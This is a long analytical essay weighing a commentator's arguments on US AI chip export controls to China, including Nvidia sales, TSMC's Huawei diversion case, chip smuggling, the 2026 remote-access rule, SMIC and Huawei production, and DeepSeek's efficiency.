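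Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right* argues that controls should be tight if AI is heading towards superintelligence, meaning systems far more capable than people, because extra computing power in the next few years could be decisive. If progress levels off, keeping Chinese customers could matter more. Culpan did not weigh the options this way. He called the chips "powerful digital weapons" without elaborating, though Wang and Delach name some military uses, including intelligence analysis and autonomous systems.

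He objects on national security grounds, specifically to giving such chips to America's largest adversary. His objection does not involve AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend, and would apply even to AI that worked perfectly.

### Nvidia's chips as tools for making chips

Culpan's second reply was that Nvidia would be selling China the means to replace Nvidia. The company advertises its GPUs as tools for designing chips and offers a software library called cuLitho for manufacturing them. When a foundry shines light through a mask to print a pattern on silicon, the light bends and blurs the pattern. Engineers correct for this by calculating a distorted mask that will print the right shape. Nvidia says GPUs do these enormous calculations orders of magnitude faster than ordinary processors.

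Culpan is right about the contradiction in Nvidia's position, but cuLitho is a weak example of the danger. Faster mask calculations save time and money, but China's chip production is limited much more by its inability to buy the most advanced lithography machines. Chip designers also need far fewer GPUs than AI companies do, and China already has plenty for them, so refusing to sell it hundreds of thousands more would do little to stop engineers from using the ones they have. The reply works better if it covers AI in general, since models trained on Nvidia's chips could help Chinese programmers move their software off CUDA.

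Culpan's third reply was that a lack of foreign chips had never been the reason for China's semiconductor effort, on which the country had spent hundreds of billions of dollars over at least 25 years. Howell and Rhodium, however, say that the American controls sped it up.

He did not directly answer the argument about money. Few H200s have gone to China, so the sums are small so far. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, and they pass through the United States, where the government collects its 25 percent as a tariff, before going to China. The import from Taiwan offsets part of the export, so the sales help the trade balance by less than their price suggests.

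Nvidia also gains less if a chip for China replaces one it could have sold elsewhere. Howell argued in the CSIS commentary that this does not happen, because Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips use a newer node and different packaging and memory. But he left out Blackwell, the generation in between, which TSMC makes on the same family of processes as the H200. That capacity is scarce too, so making H200s for China could still displace Blackwell chips.

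### Huawei's chips and the Bitdeer report

Even a strict limit on Nvidia's sales would not stop Chinese companies from designing their own AI chips and having TSMC make them. American rules have barred TSMC from supplying Huawei since 2020. On October 11, 2024, TSMC found that chips it had made for another customer had ended up with Huawei. It stopped shipments and notified the American and Taiwanese authorities, according to a Taiwanese official quoted in Fortune's *TSMC cuts off customer secretly funneling chips to Huawei* (2024). Huawei denied the allegations.

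The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. The South China Morning Post's *TSMC could face US$1 billion fine* cites an estimate by Lennart Heim of the RAND research institute that TSMC made nearly three million chips that matched Sophgo's design and probably went to Huawei.

The Commerce Department responded within weeks. Nover's *The US tells TSMC to cut off China* reported that the department ordered TSMC to stop shipping Chinese customers chips of seven nanometres or smaller that could run AI models, starting November 11. In January 2025 the department put Sophgo on the Entity List, its blacklist of foreign companies, and its Bureau of Industry and Security issued *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), which told foundries and packaging companies how to check their customers.

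Culpan wrote in Culpium on January 8, 2025, that he expected "a fine, at the least". Three months later, Reuters reported that TSMC could face a penalty of more than $1 billion, because the rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions. That report made his forecast look reasonable but didn't confirm it, because the penalty was still only a possibility.

The following week Culpan published an exclusive about another customer. Culpium's *TSMC to Make Chips for Cryptominer Bitdeer at New US Fab* reported, citing unnamed sources, that TSMC was about to start making chips in Arizona for Bitdeer, a Bitcoin-mining company. TSMC would neither confirm nor deny it. Culpan was concerned about Bitdeer's connection to Bitmain, a Chinese maker of mining machines. Bitdeer had split off from Bitmain and was run by Bitmain's co-founder Wu Jihan. Chiang Min-yen, a researcher at the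 Taipei institute DSET, had traced links from Bitmain to Sophgo and from Sophgo to Huawei. He told Culpan that Bitdeer's ties to Bitmain raised "significant red flags", though it was unclear whether Bitdeer had broken any rules.

The report contained no evidence that it had, as Culpan himself said, and his subheading called the arrangement technically legal. Some of his evidence that Bitdeer, a Singapore company, was really Chinese was thin. For example, he pointed out that most of the lawyers on its stock-market deal worked in their firms' China practices. He also reported, in Bitdeer's favour, that Wu had left Bitmain partly because he wanted to stay in cryptocurrency and Bitmain was moving into AI.

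Culpan's better question was why TSMC would take the risk. Company insiders had told him that crypto miners used to be valuable customers because they bought wafers regardless of how many working chips each one yielded. Wei had just told investors that TSMC could distinguish an AI chip from a harmless one. Culpan wrote "I believe him" but noted that TSMC had still made chips for a Huawei front company. He gave TSMC the benefit of the doubt "for now".

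### Smuggled chips

Smuggling could matter more than the sales Culpan opposed. Epoch AI estimated with 90 percent confidence that smugglers brought the equivalent of 290,000 to 1.6 million H100s into China through 2025. Its median estimate was 660,000, about a third of China's total computing power and well above the 400,000 H200s that Beijing authorised. The low end is close to what Epoch could trace in indictments and press investigations, and the rest is Epoch's attempt to account for undetected smuggling.

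In March 2026, prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro with conspiring to smuggle about $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia GPUs to China, Fortune (2026) reported. CyberScoop contrasted the new indictments with Huang's statement in 2025 that there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion".

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), from the research firm SemiAnalysis, later estimated that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips had ended up in China. That is enough power for very roughly a million chips, the same order of magnitude as Epoch's estimate. As public evidence, it noted that the value of servers China records importing from Taiwan is 75 times the value Taiwan records exporting to China.

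Legal trade can explain some of the mismatch. China counts goods by where they were made and Taiwan by where it ships them, so a server that passes legally through a third country shows up in only one set of figures. The category also includes ordinary servers, which need no licence. Nanos and colleagues acknowledged both problems and relied on price to identify AI hardware. Some shipments averaged $350,000 to $450,000 a unit, far too much for most ordinary servers. These prices are good evidence that AI hardware reached China, but they cannot show how much of it was illegal.

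In June 2026 Taiwan's government was considering curbs on AI chip sales to China, but unauthorised exports were still not a crime under Taiwanese law, according to The Business Times' *Taiwan eyes curbs on AI chip sales to China* (2026).

### The rules of November 2026

Chinese companies can use GPUs without importing them by renting computing time from data centres in other countries. The US Bureau of Industry and Security restricted this with a rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 (*BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology*, 2026). The rule requires a licence for advanced chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in China, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). It also requires licences for shipments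 to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because of the risk that chips sent there will end up in China. Companies with American headquarters can qualify for an exemption.

John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, welcomed the rule. In the committee's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), he said that America's most advanced AI chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy".

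The rule also changed what TSMC may make. Since the Sophgo affair, foundries have had to presume that an advanced chip from an unapproved designer is a restricted AI chip. Before the rule, TSMC could overcome that presumption by checking the design's computing power and other technical features. It can no longer do this for the affected Chinese customers, who need an American licence unless an exception applies.

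TSMC told staff to halt affected orders at 16 nanometres and below, according to two people quoted in The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026). It will generally limit the affected customers to 28- and 40-nanometre processes, without the fast memory or advanced packaging that AI chips need. It will also look into customers' parent companies and major shareholders, even when an order comes through a subsidiary abroad.

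Wei's assurance in January 2025 relied on the kind of technical check that Washington has now ruled out for these customers. The new scrutiny of owners is close to what Culpan and Chiang wanted for Bitdeer.

The manufacturing rule also changes the choice that Culpan described. The strongest argument for sales, as he presented it, relied on Nvidia taking business from Chinese chip designers. A source told Reuters that some of those designers were still using TSMC's 7-nanometre process until November 19, though Reuters could not verify the arrangements. Taking that capacity away weakens them without sending China more GPUs. It also makes Nvidia's chips more valuable to Chinese buyers, so a limited sale could now give Washington more leverage than it would have in December 2025, if Beijing let its companies buy.

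## Whether chip controls speed up China's own chips and AI

Culpan rejects two claims made by critics who expect measures like the November rule to strengthen China's chip industry in the long run. The critics argue that shutting out Nvidia gives local suppliers a protected market and forces Chinese engineers to do more with fewer and weaker chips.

### The case that the controls backfire

CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* accepts that China wanted to do without American technology long before the controls, but argues that the controls greatly sped up the effort, partly by winning over Chinese companies and researchers who had been less committed to it. Companies that could buy good American chips had little reason to help local suppliers improve theirs. That changed after Washington acted against the telecoms company ZTE in 2018 and Huawei in 2019, because any Chinese company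 might be next. China set up its main chip investment fund, the "Big Fund", in 2014, but CSIS found that self-sufficiency became a top national security priority only after 2018.

Huawei is the best evidence that the controls speed up China's own chipmaking. It relied on TSMC until the American ban of 2020, and in 2022 it bought almost no chipmaking equipment. By 2024 it was spending $7.3 billion a year and was the world's fourth-largest buyer (Patel, Kourabi et al., *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp*, SemiAnalysis, 2025). Huawei is unlikely to have done that if it could still order from TSMC. ITIF's *Backfire* (2025) concluded that Huawei is more innovative now than before the sanctions.

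Huawei's rotating chairman, Xu Zhijun, agrees. Tom's Hardware reported that Xu thanked the United States when an interviewer asked about LogicFolding, Huawei's method of stacking layers of circuits to make up for its older manufacturing process. Xu said Huawei would not have done it without American pressure. But Epoch AI expects the first AI chip with LogicFolding in 2030, while Nvidia, which faces no such pressure, plans to ship stacked chips in 2028. Xu also has an interest in persuading Washington that its controls are failing.

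### Culpan's answer and his earlier columns

Culpan replied in his December 2025 essay that China's effort long predated the controls. Cutting the country off from better technology "can only stifle" it, he wrote, though losing access to Nvidia might "raise the temperature a little". FDD (2025), a Washington think tank that favours tight controls, likewise pointed out that Xi Jinping's demand for self-reliance came before the American rules. The controls therefore did not start China's effort, but they could still speed it up, and the disagreement is about how much.

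Culpan's columns for Bloomberg were sceptical of what Beijing's money and orders could achieve. In September 2021 he called an $11 billion plan to expand capacity a "distraction", because China still lacked its own chipmaking equipment, materials and software. In 2022 Beijing told government agencies to replace their foreign computers with Chinese ones, and Culpan predicted that the rule would increase sales but do little for the country's technology. That is his most direct reply to the protected-market argument, but the rule put little pressure on chipmakers because a Chinese-made desktop can still contain an American processor.

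Culpan gave his harshest verdict in August 2022, writing in *China Has Painted Itself Into a Semiconductor Corner* that a 20-year effort had "largely failed to deliver". Beijing had opened corruption investigations whose main targets included the Big Fund and the $9 billion bailout of the chip company Tsinghua Unigroup.

This column makes his later argument harder to defend. If two decades of spending had achieved so little by 2022, spending alone is a poor explanation for the faster progress that followed. Either the earlier investment was about to produce results and he didn't see it at the time, or something else changed.

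He also played down the best evidence of progress. Semiconductor Manufacturing International Corporation (SMIC), China's largest foundry, had begun making chips that TechInsights analysts considered 7-nanometre. Culpan complained that people mostly saw what they wanted to see in China's achievements, but SemiAnalysis' *China’s SMIC Is Shipping 7nm Foundry ASICs* ranked SMIC's technology behind only TSMC's and Samsung's. SemiAnalysis was closer to the truth, since Huawei's Mate 60 Pro phone, released in 2023, had a 7-nanometre processor from SMIC.

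Culpan's column on the Mate 60 Pro, which Noahpinion's *Who's afraid of the Huawei Mate 60 Pro?* quotes, explained how SMIC made the phone's chip. The best lithography machines use extreme ultraviolet light and can print a very fine pattern in one exposure, but China cannot buy them. SMIC used older deep ultraviolet machines and repeated the exposure four times or more. Culpan compared the ban to one on powerful jet engines, which an aircraft maker could get around by fitting four weaker engines. It would be wasteful, he wrote, but "a sanctioned actor will get innovative". This concedes that controls can spur innovation, but not that they left SMIC better off, since a foundry with the newer machines would not need the extra steps.

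### What SMIC and Huawei can make

Patel, Ahmad and Xie (2023) of SemiAnalysis drew a much stronger conclusion from the same phone, declaring in *China AI & Semiconductors Rise* that the sanctions had failed. They thought SMIC could easily reach 30,000 wafers a month at 7 nanometres and expected a true 5-nanometre chip in 2025 or 2026.

The volume forecast was right. In 2025 SemiAnalysis put SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month by the end of the year. The 5-nanometre forecast looks too optimistic. SemiAnalysis meant a process with more than 130 million transistors per square millimetre, and Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process in mass production at 113 million, half the density of the TSMC process that Nvidia's next GPUs use. Epoch AI expects SMIC's next step, to about 137 million, to reach Huawei's AI chips in late 2028. SMIC has still done impressive work with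 its old machines. James (2026), in *Chinese fab SMIC's 7nm metal pitch beats Intel 18A*, reports that some of the wires in an SMIC phone chip that SemiAnalysis took apart were closer together than those in Intel's newest process, although the transistor density was 38 percent lower.

By September 2025 SemiAnalysis had changed its verdict, with Patel and colleagues finding that the controls had been "effective in constraining" Chinese chip production. The rules had changed in the meantime. In 2023 the firm had noted that nothing restricted the equipment for making high-bandwidth memory (HBM), the stacked memory that AI chips need. In December 2024 the United States restricted sales of HBM to China. Samsung shipped seven million stacks there in the month before the rule took full effect, and Huawei relied on this stockpile.

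Patel and colleagues predicted that Huawei's output of Ascend AI chips would fall from 805,000 in 2025 to about 300,000 in 2026 unless it could smuggle in more HBM. With unlimited memory, they thought, it could have made more than five million. Epoch AI's median estimate for 2026 is 1.5 million, divided by source of memory:

| Ascend model | Memory | Estimated units in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Slower memory that is not HBM | 750,000 |
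| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled in 2025 | 430,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| 950DT | Smuggled HBM | 80,000 |

The prediction about Chinese-made HBM was nearly right. SemiAnalysis's main mistake was to dismiss slower memory as unsuitable for the leading models. Huawei designed the 950PR for the stage when a model reads a prompt, which takes a lot of calculation but relatively little memory traffic. It also made the processor dies smaller, probably so that fewer would have defects. In this case the controls did force engineers to get more out of limited hardware, and they succeeded. But the 950PR has half the memory bandwidth of its predecessor, the 910C, so the new design recovers only part of what Huawei lost.

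Epoch AI expects Huawei's total 2026 production to provide as much computing power as 880,000 Nvidia H100s, less than 4 percent of the 23 million it expects for Nvidia's own production. If Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its share could stay around 1 percent through 2028.

AEI's *The Lithography Loophole* (2026) is more pessimistic. It calculates that China's deep ultraviolet machines can print millions of high-end dies in 2026, and calls for the United States and its allies to restrict sales and upgrades of such machines. Those dies are of limited use for AI without enough high-bandwidth memory (HBM), but the warning will matter more as China makes more of it.

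Factory capacity is scarce too. In July, Liang and Li (2026) wrote in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity* that this was a more immediate problem than chip design. The newsletter AI Central reported that SMIC planned to double its 7-nanometre capacity during the year. The November rule will make designers who had used TSMC compete for that capacity as well.

These shortages weaken the protected-market argument for now. Tom's Hardware reported that Huawei will not sell its latest AI hardware abroad because it cannot meet demand at home. A company that already sells everything it can make gains little from losing a competitor, except higher prices and more confidence to invest. The benefit would come later, if that confidence leads Huawei and SMIC to build factories.

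Market share is also a misleading measure of progress. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* cites a TrendForce projection that Chinese suppliers will have half of the country's AI chip market in 2026. In October DIGITIMES reported that Nvidia's lead over Huawei in China had shrunk by 80 percent. If China buys a million foreign chips and a million local ones, and can then no longer buy the foreign ones, the local share doubles to 100 percent even though local suppliers sell no more chips than before.

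### Separating the effect of controls from earlier plans

CSIS's *Contextualizing the National Security Concerns over China’s Domestically Produced High-End Chip* notes that SMIC was making 7-nanometre chips for Bitcoin miners by July 2022, so the controls introduced that October could neither have caused nor prevented the breakthrough. But Washington had already cut Huawei off from TSMC, and that earlier ban may have contributed to it.

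China's success in other industries shows that it does not need sanctions to catch up. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* discusses electric cars and solar panels, two industries in which China rose without comparable American controls. Tesla helped build up Chinese suppliers that now also serve its competitors. This supports Culpan's view that access to a leading foreign company can help China replace that company, although a company learns more from supplying Tesla than from buying finished GPUs.

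A closer test would compare similar companies. *Effects of U.S. Export Controls on Chinese Firms* (Albertson, Howard and Sarzosa, 2026) compares the finances of Chinese firms before and after they came under controls with those of firms that did not. Even a good comparison of this kind can miss an effect on the whole industry. If a rival outside the controls gains orders and subsidies because of Huawei's troubles, Huawei looks worse by comparison, even though China's industry may be growing faster overall.

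*Sino-US S and T Frictions and Transnational Knowledge Flows* (2025) found that American patent applications in China fell by 12 to 40 percent in restricted fields relative to other fields, while Chinese applications there did not fall significantly. But Chinese companies filed fewer patents abroad. The study suggests that losing American customers reduced their incentive to innovate, the opposite of what the argument that controls spur Chinese innovation predicts. However, companies also file abroad to protect sales, so fewer filings need not mean fewer inventions.

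Beijing's requests may be the most informative evidence. Noahpinion argued in 2023 that China would not keep asking Washington to lift the controls if they were helping. According to Patel and colleagues, Chinese negotiators asked for looser rules on HBM in 2025. Yet a few months later Beijing was turning away Nvidia's H200. Both choices fit a government that wants its own chip industry, because HBM helps Huawei make chips and the H200 competes with them. Restrictions on finished chips can therefore give local suppliers customers, while restrictions on memory, machines and foundry work stop them from serving those customers. Culpan's "can only stifle" describes restrictions on finished chips much less well than it describes the others.

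### Where DeepSeek's efficiency came from

In January 2025 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek released R1, a model widely described as comparable to OpenAI's at a fraction of the cost. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) notes that Brookings soon argued the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress by leading engineers to use computing power efficiently. Culpan called this kind of argument "asinine" in the February Culpium article *Deepseek is More Wall Street Than Silicon Valley*.

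He traced the efficiency to DeepSeek's parent, High-Flyer, a hedge fund that trades by computer. Such funds make money by reducing huge amounts of data to the little that matters, and computing costs cut into their profits. He argued that DeepSeek applied the same habits to AI and seemed to have "borrowed" from other companies' models by training on their output. He warned readers not to trust the widely quoted training cost of $6 million.

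His main technical example was Multi-head Latent Attention. As a language model writes, it stores data about the earlier text so that it doesn't have to process that text again. DeepSeek's method compresses this data to save memory. The company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese site 36Kr that the idea came to a young researcher who had been reviewing existing designs, and a team then spent several months making it work. Liang also said that the company's problem "has never been money, but the ban on high-end chips".

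Culpan added that Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance faced the same controls. If scarcity had inspired DeepSeek's approach, they should have found it first.

That inference is weak because the same rules did not leave every company equally short of chips. In a discussion translated by Schneider, Zhang and colleagues (2025) in *DeepSeek*, Chinese researchers and investors said that companies with few GPUs have to put efficiency first, while large ones want a model as quickly as possible. Methods that save computing power on 2,000 GPUs may not work well on 10,000. The participants believed DeepSeek had about 10,000 older Nvidia A100s and perhaps 3,000 H800s. Schneider and colleagues thought a partnership with ByteDance could give it "orders of magnitude more compute". It would be fairer to compare DeepSeek with equally small labs outside China, which also have few chips but are allowed to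 buy more if they can pay.

The story of the young researcher doesn't settle the matter either, because it explains who had the idea but not why DeepSeek put a team on it for months. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026) notes that DeepSeek's V3 and R1 relied on the H800, a chip whose links to other chips had been slowed. DeepSeek's engineers reserved part of each chip to manage traffic between chips, so the controls probably shaped some of their work. High-Flyer's culture may explain why they were good at that work.

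Culpan can still hold without contradiction that the controls hurt DeepSeek and did not produce it, because a shortage can change what researchers work on while reducing what they achieve overall. Liang told 36Kr that researchers always want to run larger experiments, and that DeepSeek would use as much computing power as it could. Patel and colleagues reported that using Huawei's chips later delayed DeepSeek's next model, which fits this view.

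The controls may have a more lasting effect on software. AI Central reported that by 2026 Huawei's 950PR chip was helping to run DeepSeek V4. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei and DeepSeek had also released free programming tools for the Ascend 950. Such tools make it easier for other developers to leave Nvidia's CUDA, and DeepSeek would have less reason to build them if it could buy all the Nvidia chips it wanted.

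### Censorship and the standing of Chinese models

In the same essay Culpan called censorship DeepSeek's "unsolvable weakness". He wrote that a model cannot properly explain Deng Xiaoping's 1992 tour of southern China without mentioning the killings around Tiananmen Square in 1989. DeepSeek might still excel at mathematics and science, but he thought the gaps in its knowledge of history would keep it from reaching general intelligence.

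A reader replied that Chinese models gave information about the 1989 protests and crackdown when run on a local server. If so, their training data covered these events, and DeepSeek's online service was blocking the answers. Downloaded copies of R1 also avoided some political questions, so the reader's claim that none of the models were censored goes too far. But Culpan's argument requires the information to be missing from the training data, and a model may refuse to discuss events that its training data covered.

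Chinese models have also kept improving. Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro scored highest on a broad index of capability in December 2026 among models that anyone can download, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*. The best Chinese models trail the American leaders by some months. Kimi is also a rough test of how removing a subject from training affects a model. Moonshot left out material on cyberattacks, The Next Web reported in October, and the model's score on a hacking test fell from 90.5 to 81 percent, still far above its predecessor's 33 percent.

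Leaving out history could damage a model's understanding of politics more than this test would show. But nothing in the record of Chinese models so far suggests that the omission stops them from becoming generally more capable, and when Liang described what was holding DeepSeek back, he cited chips.
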